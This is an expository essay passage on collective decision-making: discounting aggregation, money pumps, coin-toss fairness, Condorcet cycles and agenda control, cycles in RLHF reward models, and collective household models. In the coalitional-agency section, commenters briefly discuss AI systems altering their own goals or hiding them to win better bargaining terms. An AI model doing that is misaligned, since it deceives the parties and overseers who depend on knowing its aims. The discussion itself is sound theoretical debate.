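A component's discount factor is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains if the benefit arrives one period later. Suppose one component has a daily discount factor of 0.5, another has 0.9, and the whole gives them equal weight. A benefit tomorrow is worth (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 of the same benefit today, and a benefit the day after tomorrow is worth (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53 of it. The whole's discount factor is therefore 0.70 from today to tomorrow and 0.53/0.70, or about 0.76, from tomorrow to the day after. The factor rises toward 0.9 for later days, because the impatient component's valuation shrinks faster and the patient component's comes to make up nearly all of the average.

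The whole is therefore more willing to wait tomorrow than it is today, but when tomorrow comes it is just as impatient as before. Pitis uses the same two factors to explain procrastination. One objective gets 0.5 from each day of play, with a factor of 0.5. The other gets 0.3 from each day of work, with a factor of 0.9. The whole adds up their values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
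| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the whole faces the same table tomorrow and again chooses to play, so it plays forever and gets the worst result on the list.

Playing forever is the best outcome for the objective that values play, so this is not a loss for every component. An example from *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) can be turned into a real money pump. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has 0.8, and as a couple they choose whatever gives them the highest total utility. If they can each have 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they prefer to wait for the 15, because 15 × (0.5²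 + 0.8²) = 13.35 is more than 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13.

Now suppose they are due to receive the 10 tomorrow. Today they will pay a small fee to exchange it for 15 the day after. Tomorrow, if they didn't foresee the offer to change back, they will pay another fee to accept it. They end up with the 10 minus two fees, which is worse for both of them. Vetoes would have protected them, since Constantine would have blocked the first exchange and Patience the second.

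Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem extends beyond adding up utilities. Any smooth rule that gives a group with different discount factors a collective utility function must follow a single member's preferences if it respects unanimity and never leads to reversals like this. In their experiments, participants chose benefits for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters favored the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

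Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this result depends on the extra assumption that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without it, a group can stick to its plans and still give every member some weight, if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every period. For two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights become 0.36 and 0.64 after one period, when rescaled to sum to 1. After ten periods, the patient member has 99.7% of the weight.

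Pitis derives the same rule independently, and it stops the procrastinator from putting off work. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9, so starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for another day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the merged agent starts work as planned.

This has the same structure as Critch's result. Bob gives up influence in the event of rain because he doesn't expect rain, and an impatient component gives up influence in the distant future because it doesn't care much about it. In both cases the components gain by trading, and the weights have to change for the whole to honor the trade. The weights also act as a hidden state, since an observer can't predict what the whole will do without knowing how long ago the agreement began and what has happened since.

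Whether the whole should honor the trade is a separate question. Millner and Heal imagine identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly. A planner who gave the sisters equal weights again ten years later would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada, although nothing unforeseeable had happened. This is a good argument for holding two people to an agreement they made themselves.

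It is less convincing if the components are generations. Pitis points out that a society that never revises its plans lets the first generation decide everything, and suggests a compromise in which the whole mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones at every step, so that the influence of the past fades. In a version of the procrastination example where tastes gradually change, a slow fade gives the first decision-maker 3.198 of the 3.200 they could get with full control, and later preferences still take over eventually.

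### Coin tosses and fairness

Harsanyi's theorem also has trouble with a case that the economist Peter Diamond described in 1967. A society must give a good that it can't divide to either Alice or Bob, and it is indifferent between the two outcomes. Many people would still prefer to toss a coin, because that gives both a fair chance. But independence rules out this preference, because if the two outcomes are equally good, an even chance of each is exactly as good as either. With equal weights, a weighted sum also comes to the same total whether or not the society tosses a coin.

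A whole that strictly prefers the toss seems open to exploitation. Suppose the coin lands in Alice's favor. If the whole still prefers a toss to giving Alice the good, it will pay for another toss, and then another. Mark Machina discussed this problem in 1989 using the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses asks for a second toss, and the mother refuses because they have already had a fair one. Her refusal protects her from the money pump, but only because she lets the past affect her choice. This violates the principle that only what lies ahead should matter, which Gustafsson's argument for completeness relied on.

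Scott Garrabrant defends choices like hers in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays from 2022. He rejects the independence axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to bind themselves to arrangements they agreed were fair, or would have agreed were fair. He multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Suppose the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and going without is worth 0. If Alice is certain to get it, the product of the two people's expected utilities is 1 × 0 = 0. If they toss a coin, the product is ½ × ½ = ¼, so this rule favors the toss. John Nash had proposed maximizing a product of this kind in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, with each person's utility measured from what they would get if the talks failed.

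Multiplication also removes the need for a common unit of utility. If we double all of Alice's numbers, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the ranking now depends on where zero is set, and Alice and Bob may disagree about that.

In a single decision, any option that maximizes the product also maximizes some weighted sum, provided lotteries are available. In the coin example, the weights are equal and every allocation has the same weighted sum, so the toss can break the tie. The two approaches differ over several decisions, because the product implies different weights for different sets of options, while Harsanyi's whole must keep the same weights throughout.

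### Protecting the players jointly

Coherence can also apply to several choosers without assuming that they merge, if it requires only that no outsider can profit from all of them together. Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle applied it this way to games in 1990. They observed that a player's choice reveals a bet the player would accept. Someone who picks one move over another must expect it to do at least as well, and so should accept a bet that pays the difference between the two results. An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if no outsider can combine such bets to make money when that outcome occurs and never lose money otherwise.

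In David and John's Prisoner's Dilemma about waiving their vetoes, David gets half a unit of utility less if he waives his veto than if he keeps it, whatever John does. If a unit of utility is worth a dollar, then by waiving he shows that he would accept a bet that costs him 50 cents for certain. The same is true of John. The only jointly coherent outcome is that both keep their vetoes, so the no-arbitrage test rules out cooperation here.

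Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it can occur in a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a device recommends a move to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red knows that the cross traffic has a green light, and so has a good reason to stop. The light coordinates the drivers, but they still want to get to different places and don't act on a common utility function. A group can therefore be protected from arbitrage without being a single agent.

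### Coalitional agency

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that agents who join forces shouldn't usually become one expected utility maximizer. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and every slice is worth as much to them as the last. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it, in which case a tiny bribe could change its decision. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide who gets everything, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

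Ngo also thinks that real agents can't foresee every decision they will face and can lie about what they want. They could bargain over procedures that work even if the parties look out for themselves, rather than over outcomes. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each can guarantee themselves at least half by their own standards without trusting the other. Ngo calls an agent built from such procedures a coalitional agent. It might use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to settle values. He conjectures that ideal bargainers would often arrive at something like this. He sees Critch's shifting weights as evidence for using markets, since traders who predict well also gain influence. He describes these ideas as vague and tentative.

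One reader objected that the cake example underestimates how much Alice and Bob would gain by merging. If cake is easier to supply to one of them, and neither knows in advance which one, both should welcome an agent that gives all the cake to that person. Each would get a little more than twice as much cake half the time. Ngo agreed about ideal agents but doubted that the deal would last, because both would have reasons to misreport how easy they are to supply, and whichever one learned that no more cake was coming would want to leave.

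Another reader argued that two AI systems would want a merger on the Pareto frontier, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Every such merger, the reader said, produces an expected utility maximizer, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. For components with the same beliefs, this follows from the mathematics behind Harsanyi's theorem. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions, their choices will sometimes conflict and waste resources. They could avoid this if one spouse decided everything and promised to take the other's wishes into account, but the other would be foolish to agree without a way to enforce that promise. So spouses, like countries, accept some waste to keep some power.

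Computer programs might be able to enforce such a promise. In another comment, a reader described a scheme in which two systems jointly supervise the building of a successor that runs agreed code, then give it their resources. Ngo accepted that this could work if the code states a utility function that both sides can read. But if the successor is a neural network that nobody can interpret, neither side knows what it is agreeing to. A system might also change its own goals to get better terms, for example by making itself truly furious whenever it gets too little cake. One reply was that a superintelligent system could guess the other side's original goals from its history. Ngo wasn't convinced, because an equally intelligent system can put as much effort into hiding its goals as the other puts into finding them.

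This disagreement is mostly about which mergers are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about buyers and sellers partly supports Ngo when the parties have private information. But the frontier argument is stronger for systems that can inspect each other, or that can commit before they know who will benefit.

One reader worried that if expected utility maximizers can merge more easily than other agents, people and AI systems that share human values might feel pressure to adopt simple utility functions before they understand what they want, just to join a winning coalition or defend themselves against one. Ngo thought the pressure would favor goals that others can easily understand, whether or not the agent maximizes expected utility. Companies can merge partly because they all aim to make money for shareholders, and royal marriages could unite kingdoms because a king's interests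 were simpler than his country's. A dictator could also bring a country into a powerful coalition in return for a personal seat on its council, while the citizens of a democracy might not want their leader to have that much power.

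## Majority voting, preference cycles and control of the agenda

Most committees and legislatures decide by majority vote, rather than merging into one agent or giving every member a veto. Majority voting is how Ana, Ben and Chloe lost $90 on their holiday booking. Their rankings form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the 18th century. One majority prefers the mountains to the coast, another prefers the coast to the city, and a third prefers the city to the mountains.

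Suppose each of them values a first choice at $20, a second choice at $10 and a third choice at nothing:

| | Mountains | Coast | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20 | $10 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $20 | $10 |
| Chloe | $10 | $0 | $20 |

They hold the mountain booking, and the travel agent now charges each of them only $1 per exchange. If they consider each offer on its own, the agent can again sell them the city, then the coast, then the mountains, leaving each of them $3 poorer.

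### Voters who look ahead

Now suppose they know that the agent will make these three offers in this order, and that a refusal ends the sequence. If they reached the third offer, Ana and Chloe would vote to go back to the mountains. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up in the mountains after paying three fees. Ben and Chloe would rather stop at the city after paying one, so the group will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between the mountains for free and the city for $1, and Ben and Chloe vote for the city.

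The pump fails, because the group pays one fee and gets something a majority wanted. But the agent still moves the group from the mountains to the city, which costs Ana $21. The agent needs the third offer to do this, even though the group never reaches it. Without it, the group would end up at the coast if it accepted the second offer. Ana and Ben would accept that offer, so the first offer would in effect be a choice between the mountains and the coast, and Ana and Chloe would turn the first offer down.

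The agent can also take money from the farsighted group for nothing, using the trick the dean played on the professor. The agent first asks each of them for $1 to leave them with the mountains. If they refuse, the agent will offer them the coast for free, and if they refuse that, the city for free. Ben and Chloe would accept the city, so the group would have to choose between the coast and the city at the second offer, and Ana and Ben would take the coast. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to the coast. Ana and Chloe prefer the mountains less $1, so they vote to pay, and would do so at any price below $10 each. All three would have been better off if the group had refused everything, but they cannot commit to that.

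### The order of the votes

A group can stop the cycle by dropping any option that loses a vote. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out, the price is that the result may be arbitrary, because it depends on which pair comes first. This is true whether or not the voters look ahead:

| First vote | Second vote | Short-sighted voters choose | Farsighted voters choose |
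|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains or coast | Winner or city | City | Coast |
| Coast or city | Winner or mountains | Mountains | City |
| City or mountains | Winner or coast | Coast | Mountains |

In the first row, short-sighted voters pick the mountains over the coast and then the city over the mountains. Farsighted voters know that the city would beat the mountains but lose to the coast. For them, the first vote is in effect between the city and the coast, so Ana votes against the mountains, her favorite. With either kind of voter, whoever chooses the order of the votes can get any of the three results.

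Other voting rules have problems of their own. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule for combining the members' rankings meets all of these conditions:

- The rule turns any combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
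- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Awarding points for each place in a member's ranking satisfies the first but fails the third. Suppose three members of a club rank the mountains first, the coast second and the city last, while two rank the coast first, the city second and the mountains last. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the coast beats the mountains by 7 points to 6. If the club drops the city from the list and a first place is worth 1 point, the mountains win by 3 to 2. So a member who wants the coast has a reason to keep the city on the list, even though the city has no chance of winning.

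Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to groups that can measure how much their members care. If the dollar values in the table are comparable, Ana, Ben and Chloe can add them up, as Harsanyi's merged agent would. Each destination is worth $30 in total, so the group is indifferent among all three and won't pay a fee to exchange one for another.

### Leading a majority anywhere

With only three options, an agenda setter can at most choose among them. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that the setter's power is much greater when policies can vary along several dimensions, such as spending on roads and on schools. Unless one policy beats or ties all others, a setter can lead short-sighted majority voters from any policy to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended this result to a much wider class of preferences and found that the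 cycles cover the whole space of policies except under extremely restrictive conditions.

Dividing money is the simplest case. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have $20 each in a club account, and the treasurer may propose new divisions but has no vote:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| After the first vote | $21 | $21 | $0 | $18 |
| After the second vote | $22 | $0 | $1 | $37 |
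| After the third vote | $0 | $1 | $2 | $57 |

Each proposal gives two members an extra dollar and takes everything from the third, so short-sighted members pass it by two to one. After three votes, the members have together lost $57 of their $60, and each is worse off than at the start.

Theorists long thought that foresight would protect voters from much of this. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that farsighted voters limit what the setter can achieve if the setter has to fix the series of proposals in advance. But many real committee chairs can see the result of one vote before choosing the next proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues studied this case in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), assuming that the number of rounds is limited, that everyone looks ahead, and that the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals. They proved that,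 given enough rounds, the setter always gets their favorite policy if and only if the situation is "manipulable", meaning that for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer.

The treasurer's table shows why foresight doesn't help. Suppose the members know that there will be three rounds of voting, and that the treasurer chooses between equally cheap votes alphabetically by member's name. If they reject the first proposal, the treasurer has two rounds left, enough to reach the division in the third row. If they accept it, they end up with the division in the last row. Ben and Chloe each get a dollar more in the last row than in the third, so they vote yes. They vote yes in the next two rounds for the same reason. Chloe knowingly supports a first proposal that takes away her $20, because rejecting it would leave her with $1 instead of $2.

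Ali and colleagues show that three rounds are enough in problems of this kind under simple majority rule. Policy choices that don't involve money are almost always manipulable if they have at least three dimensions. A setter who faces a simpler choice can therefore gain by combining it with other issues, including ones the legislature has already settled.

Even with only two options, the result of a majority vote can depend on whether issues are combined. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes Ostrogorski's paradox, which also applies to committees. Suppose five members compare two candidates, X and Y, on three issues. Each of the first three members prefers X on two issues and Y on a different third issue. The other two members prefer Y on every issue. If each member votes for the candidate they prefer on more issues, X wins by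 three to two. If they vote issue by issue, Y wins each issue by three to two.

The setter's power depends on a deadline. Earlier research found that when negotiations have no deadline, the chance to reopen any decision severely limits the setter. As Ali and colleagues point out, a setter therefore has a reason to invent one.

### Experiments with committees

Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a practical reason to study agendas. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. The members disagreed strongly about several hundred possible fleets, and Plott and Levine, who had preferences of their own, had a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They didn't yet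 know how wide that range of circumstances was.

Later experiments suggest that groups often tolerate this kind of control. Plott and Merlob found in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* that a designer could use subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules to steer groups toward the designer's preferred outcome, and that participants considered the procedure fair. In Fischbacher and Schudy's laboratory study, *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, and in some groups a chair chose the order. The chairs chose orders that benefited themselves, but the other members did little to punish them, because chairs returned favors more often than ordinary members.

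These results count against the expectation that exploitation will make groups coherent. A person who trades in a circle and ends up $60 poorer will probably notice. A committee member who lost a vote under a procedure that seemed fair may not see any exploitation, and the chair, who does see it, doesn't want to end it. The members who benefited won't complain either, so the group can remain incoherent for as long as the chair controls the agenda.

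Agenda setters in real legislatures may have even more influence than the standard models suggest. Most of those models assume that each vote is between a proposal and an alternative and eliminates the loser, but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that agendas in the United States Congress often have a different form. If a setter can use any form that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda has more influence on the outcome, even when members vote strategically.

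### How often cycles occur

Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters have 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings. Twelve of these produce a cycle. If every combination is equally likely, the probability of a cycle is about 5.6% for three voters and about 8.8% for a very large electorate. Real voters don't choose their rankings at random, so these figures are only a benchmark.

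Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies in 2014 and counted 25 cycles in 265 real votes, or 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about a vote if it contains a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann examined 883 three-candidate contests from ballots of Britain's Electoral Reform Society and found cycles in only 0.7%. A database of 189 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council.

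Cycles are rare in elections partly because voters tend to place the candidates along a line, for example from left to right. Suppose the choice is between a small, a medium and a large budget, and everyone prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. Nobody then ranks the medium budget last. This rules out a cycle, because a cycle among three options requires each one to be some voter's last choice, as the mountains are for Ben, the coast for Chloe and the city for Ana. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences have this shape, the favorite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, beats every alternative.

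It does not follow that a majority is safe from exploitation 99% of the time, because election candidates put themselves forward for their own reasons, whereas an exploiter can search for options that produce a cycle. The treasurer could always find one, because for any division of money among the three members, some other division gives two of them more. Many votes also leave cycles undetected. For example, a legislature that compares a bill with only one amendment doesn't find out how either would have done against a third version.

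### Cycles in one person's choices

One person can also produce a Condorcet cycle, by letting several criteria "vote". In an experiment that May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used to argue against utility theory, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit reproduce the descriptions:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
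|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Candidate B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| Candidate C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. If carelessness had caused the cycles, some should have gone the other way, so May concluded that these students were choosing whichever candidate won on more criteria.

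The other 45 students had consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent. A more recent experiment, reported in *Transitive mate preferences*, also found evidence of consistency. Wang, He and He asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and compared eight models of how they chose. The four models that rule out cycles all explained the choices better than the four that allow them.

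One person can also resolve a preference cycle in a way that a group may not be able to. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can weigh an advantage on one criterion against a disadvantage on another, and are more inclined to do so once they realize their preferences form a cycle. Someone can decide that good looks are worth a certain amount of wealth. But Ana and Ben can't work out how much of her disappointment equals a given amount of his just by thinking harder. They have to negotiate, and each has a reason to exaggerate their disappointment.

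Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that a preference cycle isn't always a sign of irrationality, especially in a group that uses majority rule because it is fair. They see a panel of doctors voting on one patient's treatment differently, because only the patient's welfare matters, so perhaps the panel's choices should be as consistent as one person's. Giving every doctor an equal vote wouldn't justify repeatedly switching treatments.

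### What the remedies cost

A legislature can require the setter to announce every proposal in advance. Ali and colleagues test this with three voters and four policies, listed here from best to worst:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |
| Setter (no vote) | W | X | Y | Z |

The current policy is Z. With three rounds and no fixed agenda, the setter can propose Y, then X, then W, and all three pass even if the voters look ahead. The legislature ends up with W, although every voter prefers Z. Voters 1 and 3 support the first proposal because rejecting it would lead to X, which they like even less than W.

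If the setter has to fix the agenda in advance, the best outcome they can get is X, by proposing X first and Y second. Voters 1 and 2 accept X because rejecting it would lead to Y. The rule protects the voters from W, but voters 1 and 3 still prefer the policy they started with to X.

A fixed agenda can also help the setter, because it makes the setter's threats believable. The working-paper version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), includes a case in which X beats both W and Z, W beats Y, and Y beats Z. The setter can get only X without a fixed agenda, but with one can propose W first and Y second, and the voters accept W to avoid Y. If the setter could change the second proposal, the voters would reject W, knowing that the setter would then propose X.

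Another remedy is to require more than a simple majority. Suppose a cycle has *k* options. No voter with a consistent ranking can support all *k* steps around the cycle, so each supports at most *k* − 1. Average support for a step is therefore at most (*k* − 1)/*k*, and if every change needs a larger share than that, at least one step fails. To rule out cycles of three options, a group has to require more than two thirds of the votes, and to rule out cycles of twelve, more than eleven twelfths.

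High thresholds block many changes that most members want, and they don't stop a setter who can divide money. Suppose ten members have $20 each and any change needs nine votes. The treasurer proposes taking everything from the first member and giving the others a cent each, then does the same to the second member, and so on. If the members are short-sighted, each proposal passes by nine votes to one, and after ten rounds they have 45 cents between them. Ali and colleagues prove that even if members are farsighted, a setter who can combine policies with payments gets their favorite policy under any rule that gives no single voter a veto, in no more rounds than there are voters.

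A veto for each member would stop both the travel agent and the treasurer, but it would also block changes that hurt one member a little and help everyone else a lot. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, describes the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off. Requiring more votes makes it harder for other people to impose decisions that hurt you, but reaching agreement then takes more time and bargaining. In their model, the best rule minimizes the total losses from imposed decisions and from bargaining, and it needn't be either a simple majority or unanimity. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) tested this model in a laboratory by letting groups choose their own voting rules.

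Members can also pay one another for votes. When the farsighted group first had to choose between the mountains and the city, switching would have cost Ana $21 and gained Ben and Chloe $9 each. Ana could have offered Ben $10 to vote against it. Chloe could have made Ben a counteroffer, but Ana could always have outbid her because Ben and Chloe would have gained only $18 in total from switching. If members can buy votes freely and keep their promises, the losers can afford to block any exchange that reduces the group's total wealth.

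But Ana might have to pay as much as $18 to keep a booking she already had, and the agent could make another offer tomorrow. Deals under majority rule are also unstable, because any two members can agree to take money from the third, who can then win one of them over with a better offer. A setter who controls the payments can use them to exploit the group. Ali and colleagues show that the setter may not have to pay anyone, because being able to offer payments is enough.

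### Cycles among human raters

Developers of AI chatbots also have to combine the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. In the usual version, the scores *r* are meant to satisfy

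P(raters prefer *y* to *y′*) = e^*r*(*y*) / (e^*r*(*y*) + e^*r*(*y′*))

so a response with a higher score should win more than half of its comparisons.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can match the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. If three raters rank three responses as Ana, Ben and Chloe rank their holidays, each response beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the third by the same margin. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which implies that raters are evenly divided on every pair, when in fact they split two to one on each.

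Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three raters rank the responses at random according to fixed weights, the chance that there is no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. Each rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the responses' weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

The case of three raters with equal weights shows why. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others. With 30 responses, there are ten groups, and the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56%. With 300 responses, it is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The overall chance of avoiding a cycle is lower still, because cycles can also occur among responses from different groups.

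Reward models can still be useful. A single cycle among a thousand bad responses makes it impossible for a score to match every majority preference, but it wouldn't matter to a chatbot that never gives those responses. Real raters also agree more than the random model assumes, for example about whether an answer is correct. A more serious problem is that there may be no response that wins a majority vote against each of the others. Liu and colleagues show that, with three raters, the chance of having such a response falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of responses, so quadrupling *n* cuts the chance by about half.

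A single score gives the chatbot a consistent target, but only by overruling some majorities. If training maximizes the score without keeping the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, the chatbot tends to give the same response every time. Liu and colleagues compare this with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise preferences directly. Two models compete to give the response that raters are more likely to prefer. If one response beats all others, both models learn to give it. Otherwise they learn to vary their answers, and in a three-way cycle like the holiday one they give each response a third of the time. No other policy beats this mixture on average. However, whichever response the chatbot gives, a majority would still prefer another, so the chatbot must not let users exchange answers for a fee.

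The same problem affects rankings of AI systems. Many leaderboards give each system one score based on people's comparisons, which forces the systems into a single order even if the comparisons form a cycle. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, replace the score with a similar game between two players, each of whom chooses a mixture of systems. For each kind of task, their method reports every system in the equilibrium mixture, so a three-way cycle produces three winners.

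## Households as a test: efficient decisions without a single utility function

Two spouses who disagree can't outvote each other, so they have to bargain, take turns or give way. Couples buy things together for years, and surveys in many countries record what they buy. Economists have used these records to test whether a couple behaves like a single utility maximizer. If it doesn't, they test whether its decisions are at least Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither spouse could be made better off without making the other worse off.

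### The household as one consumer

Economists long treated each household as one utility maximizer, an assumption they now call the unitary model. Paul Samuelson justified it in 1956 by imagining a family whose members agree on how much each person's wants should count. Gary Becker later imagined a family head who cares about everyone and controls enough of the money to make selfish relatives cooperate. The model also suited the available data, because household surveys usually report total spending but not who consumes what (*Individual Level Inequality*, 2026).

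The unitary model makes two predictions that economists can check without observing how a household makes its decisions. One is income pooling. As Pollak explains, a couple's spending should depend on their total income from sources other than work, but not on which partner receives it.

The other prediction concerns prices. Suppose the price of tea rises by a cent, and somebody gives the household just enough money to afford what it bought before. The household may still change its purchases, for instance by drinking more coffee. The compensated response of good *i* to the price of good *j* is

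*S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ · ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*m*

where *x* stands for quantities, *p* for prices and *m* for income. Economists call the table of all these responses the Slutsky matrix. For a utility maximizer, the matrix is symmetric. If a one-cent rise in the price of tea leads the household to buy two more cups of coffee a year, a one-cent rise in the price of coffee leads it to buy two more cups of tea. This is because both numbers are second derivatives of the same function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility, and the order of differentiation makes no difference.

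### Weights that move

In 1988, Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a less demanding model, the collective model, in which the spouses have their own utility functions and reach Pareto-efficient decisions. In its standard form, they maximize

*μ* · *u*(wife) + (1 − *μ*) · *u*(husband)

This looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, but the weight *μ* can change with prices, earnings and anything else that affects the spouses' bargaining positions. If *μ* never changed, the couple would have one utility function and the unitary model would be correct.

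When *μ* does change, a price rise affects purchases in two ways. The couple responds as a single consumer would, and the price rise may also give one spouse more say. The Slutsky matrix then becomes

*S*ᵢⱼ = *Σ*ᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ

Here *Σ* is the symmetric matrix the couple would have if *μ* stayed fixed, *a*ᵢ is the extra amount of good *i* they buy as *μ* rises, and *b*ⱼ is the effect on *μ* of a compensated rise in the price of good *j*. The products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ form a matrix of rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

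Suppose that when the price of wine rises, the wife gets a larger say in the budget and uses it to buy more tea. If the price of tea doesn't affect her say, then the response of tea to the price of wine includes this extra effect, but the response of wine to the price of tea doesn't. The matrix is no longer symmetric, but the departures from symmetry must follow a pattern because they all come from one changing weight.

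Testing for this pattern in a group of *K* people requires at least 2*K* + 1 goods, because the group's responses always fit the pattern if it buys fewer. For a couple the minimum is five, and a household of two adults buys far more kinds of goods than that. A committee of ten would have to buy at least 21 before this test could detect inefficient decisions.

### A couple with a money pump

Suppose a wife eats only cheese and her husband eats only fruit. They have $12 a week for food, and whoever's food is more expensive that week gets most of the money:

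| | Price per pound of cheese and fruit | Wife's budget | Husband's budget | Cheese and fruit bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 and $1 | $9 | $3 | 4.5 and 3 pounds | $10.50 |
| Week 2 | $1 and $2 | $3 | $9 | 3 and 4.5 pounds | $10.50 |

Each week's decision is efficient. The couple spends all the money on food that one of them wants, so the only way to give one spouse more is to give the other less. But no utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both weeks' choices. In week 1 they could have bought the week 2 basket and had $1.50 left over, so their choice implies that they prefer the week 1 basket. By the same reasoning, their choice in week 2 implies that they prefer the week 2 basket.

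This happens because the weight *μ* changes too much between the weeks. If each spouse's utility is the logarithm of the amount they eat, *μ* is 3/4 in the first week and 1/4 in the second. With any fixed weight, the couple would never buy more cheese when cheese is expensive. They could still have protected each other from the price changes by giving $8 to the spouse with the expensive food. They would then have bought 4 pounds of each food for $12 in both weeks, as would a single consumer who wanted equal amounts of both. Giving that spouse $9 instead overcompensates for the higher price.

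The money pump is worth

($12 − $10.50) + ($12 − $10.50) = $3

on total spending of $24, or 12.5%. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, show that this amount is also what the buyer could have saved by purchasing the same baskets in a different order. If the couple had bought the week 2 basket first and the week 1 basket second, they would have had the same 7.5 pounds of each food for $21.

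If they had split the $12 evenly in both weeks, the wife would have eaten 3 and 6 pounds of cheese instead of 4.5 and 3, and the husband 6 and 3 pounds of fruit instead of 3 and 4.5. If a pound of food is worth as much to them in one week as in the other, both would have been better off. So decisions that are efficient each week can still be wasteful over two weeks. But to get this gain, the wife has to give up $3 in the first week and trust her husband to do the same in the second.

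An outsider will find it harder to take the $3 if both spouses must agree to every trade. If the outsider offers to swap the first week's basket for the second week's, the wife will veto the trade because she would lose 1.5 pounds of cheese. The husband would veto the reverse swap a week later. The outsider would do better if the spouse with more say that week could trade for both of them. The wife would pay a small fee to swap a basket with more fruit for one with more cheese, and the next week her husband would pay to swap it back.

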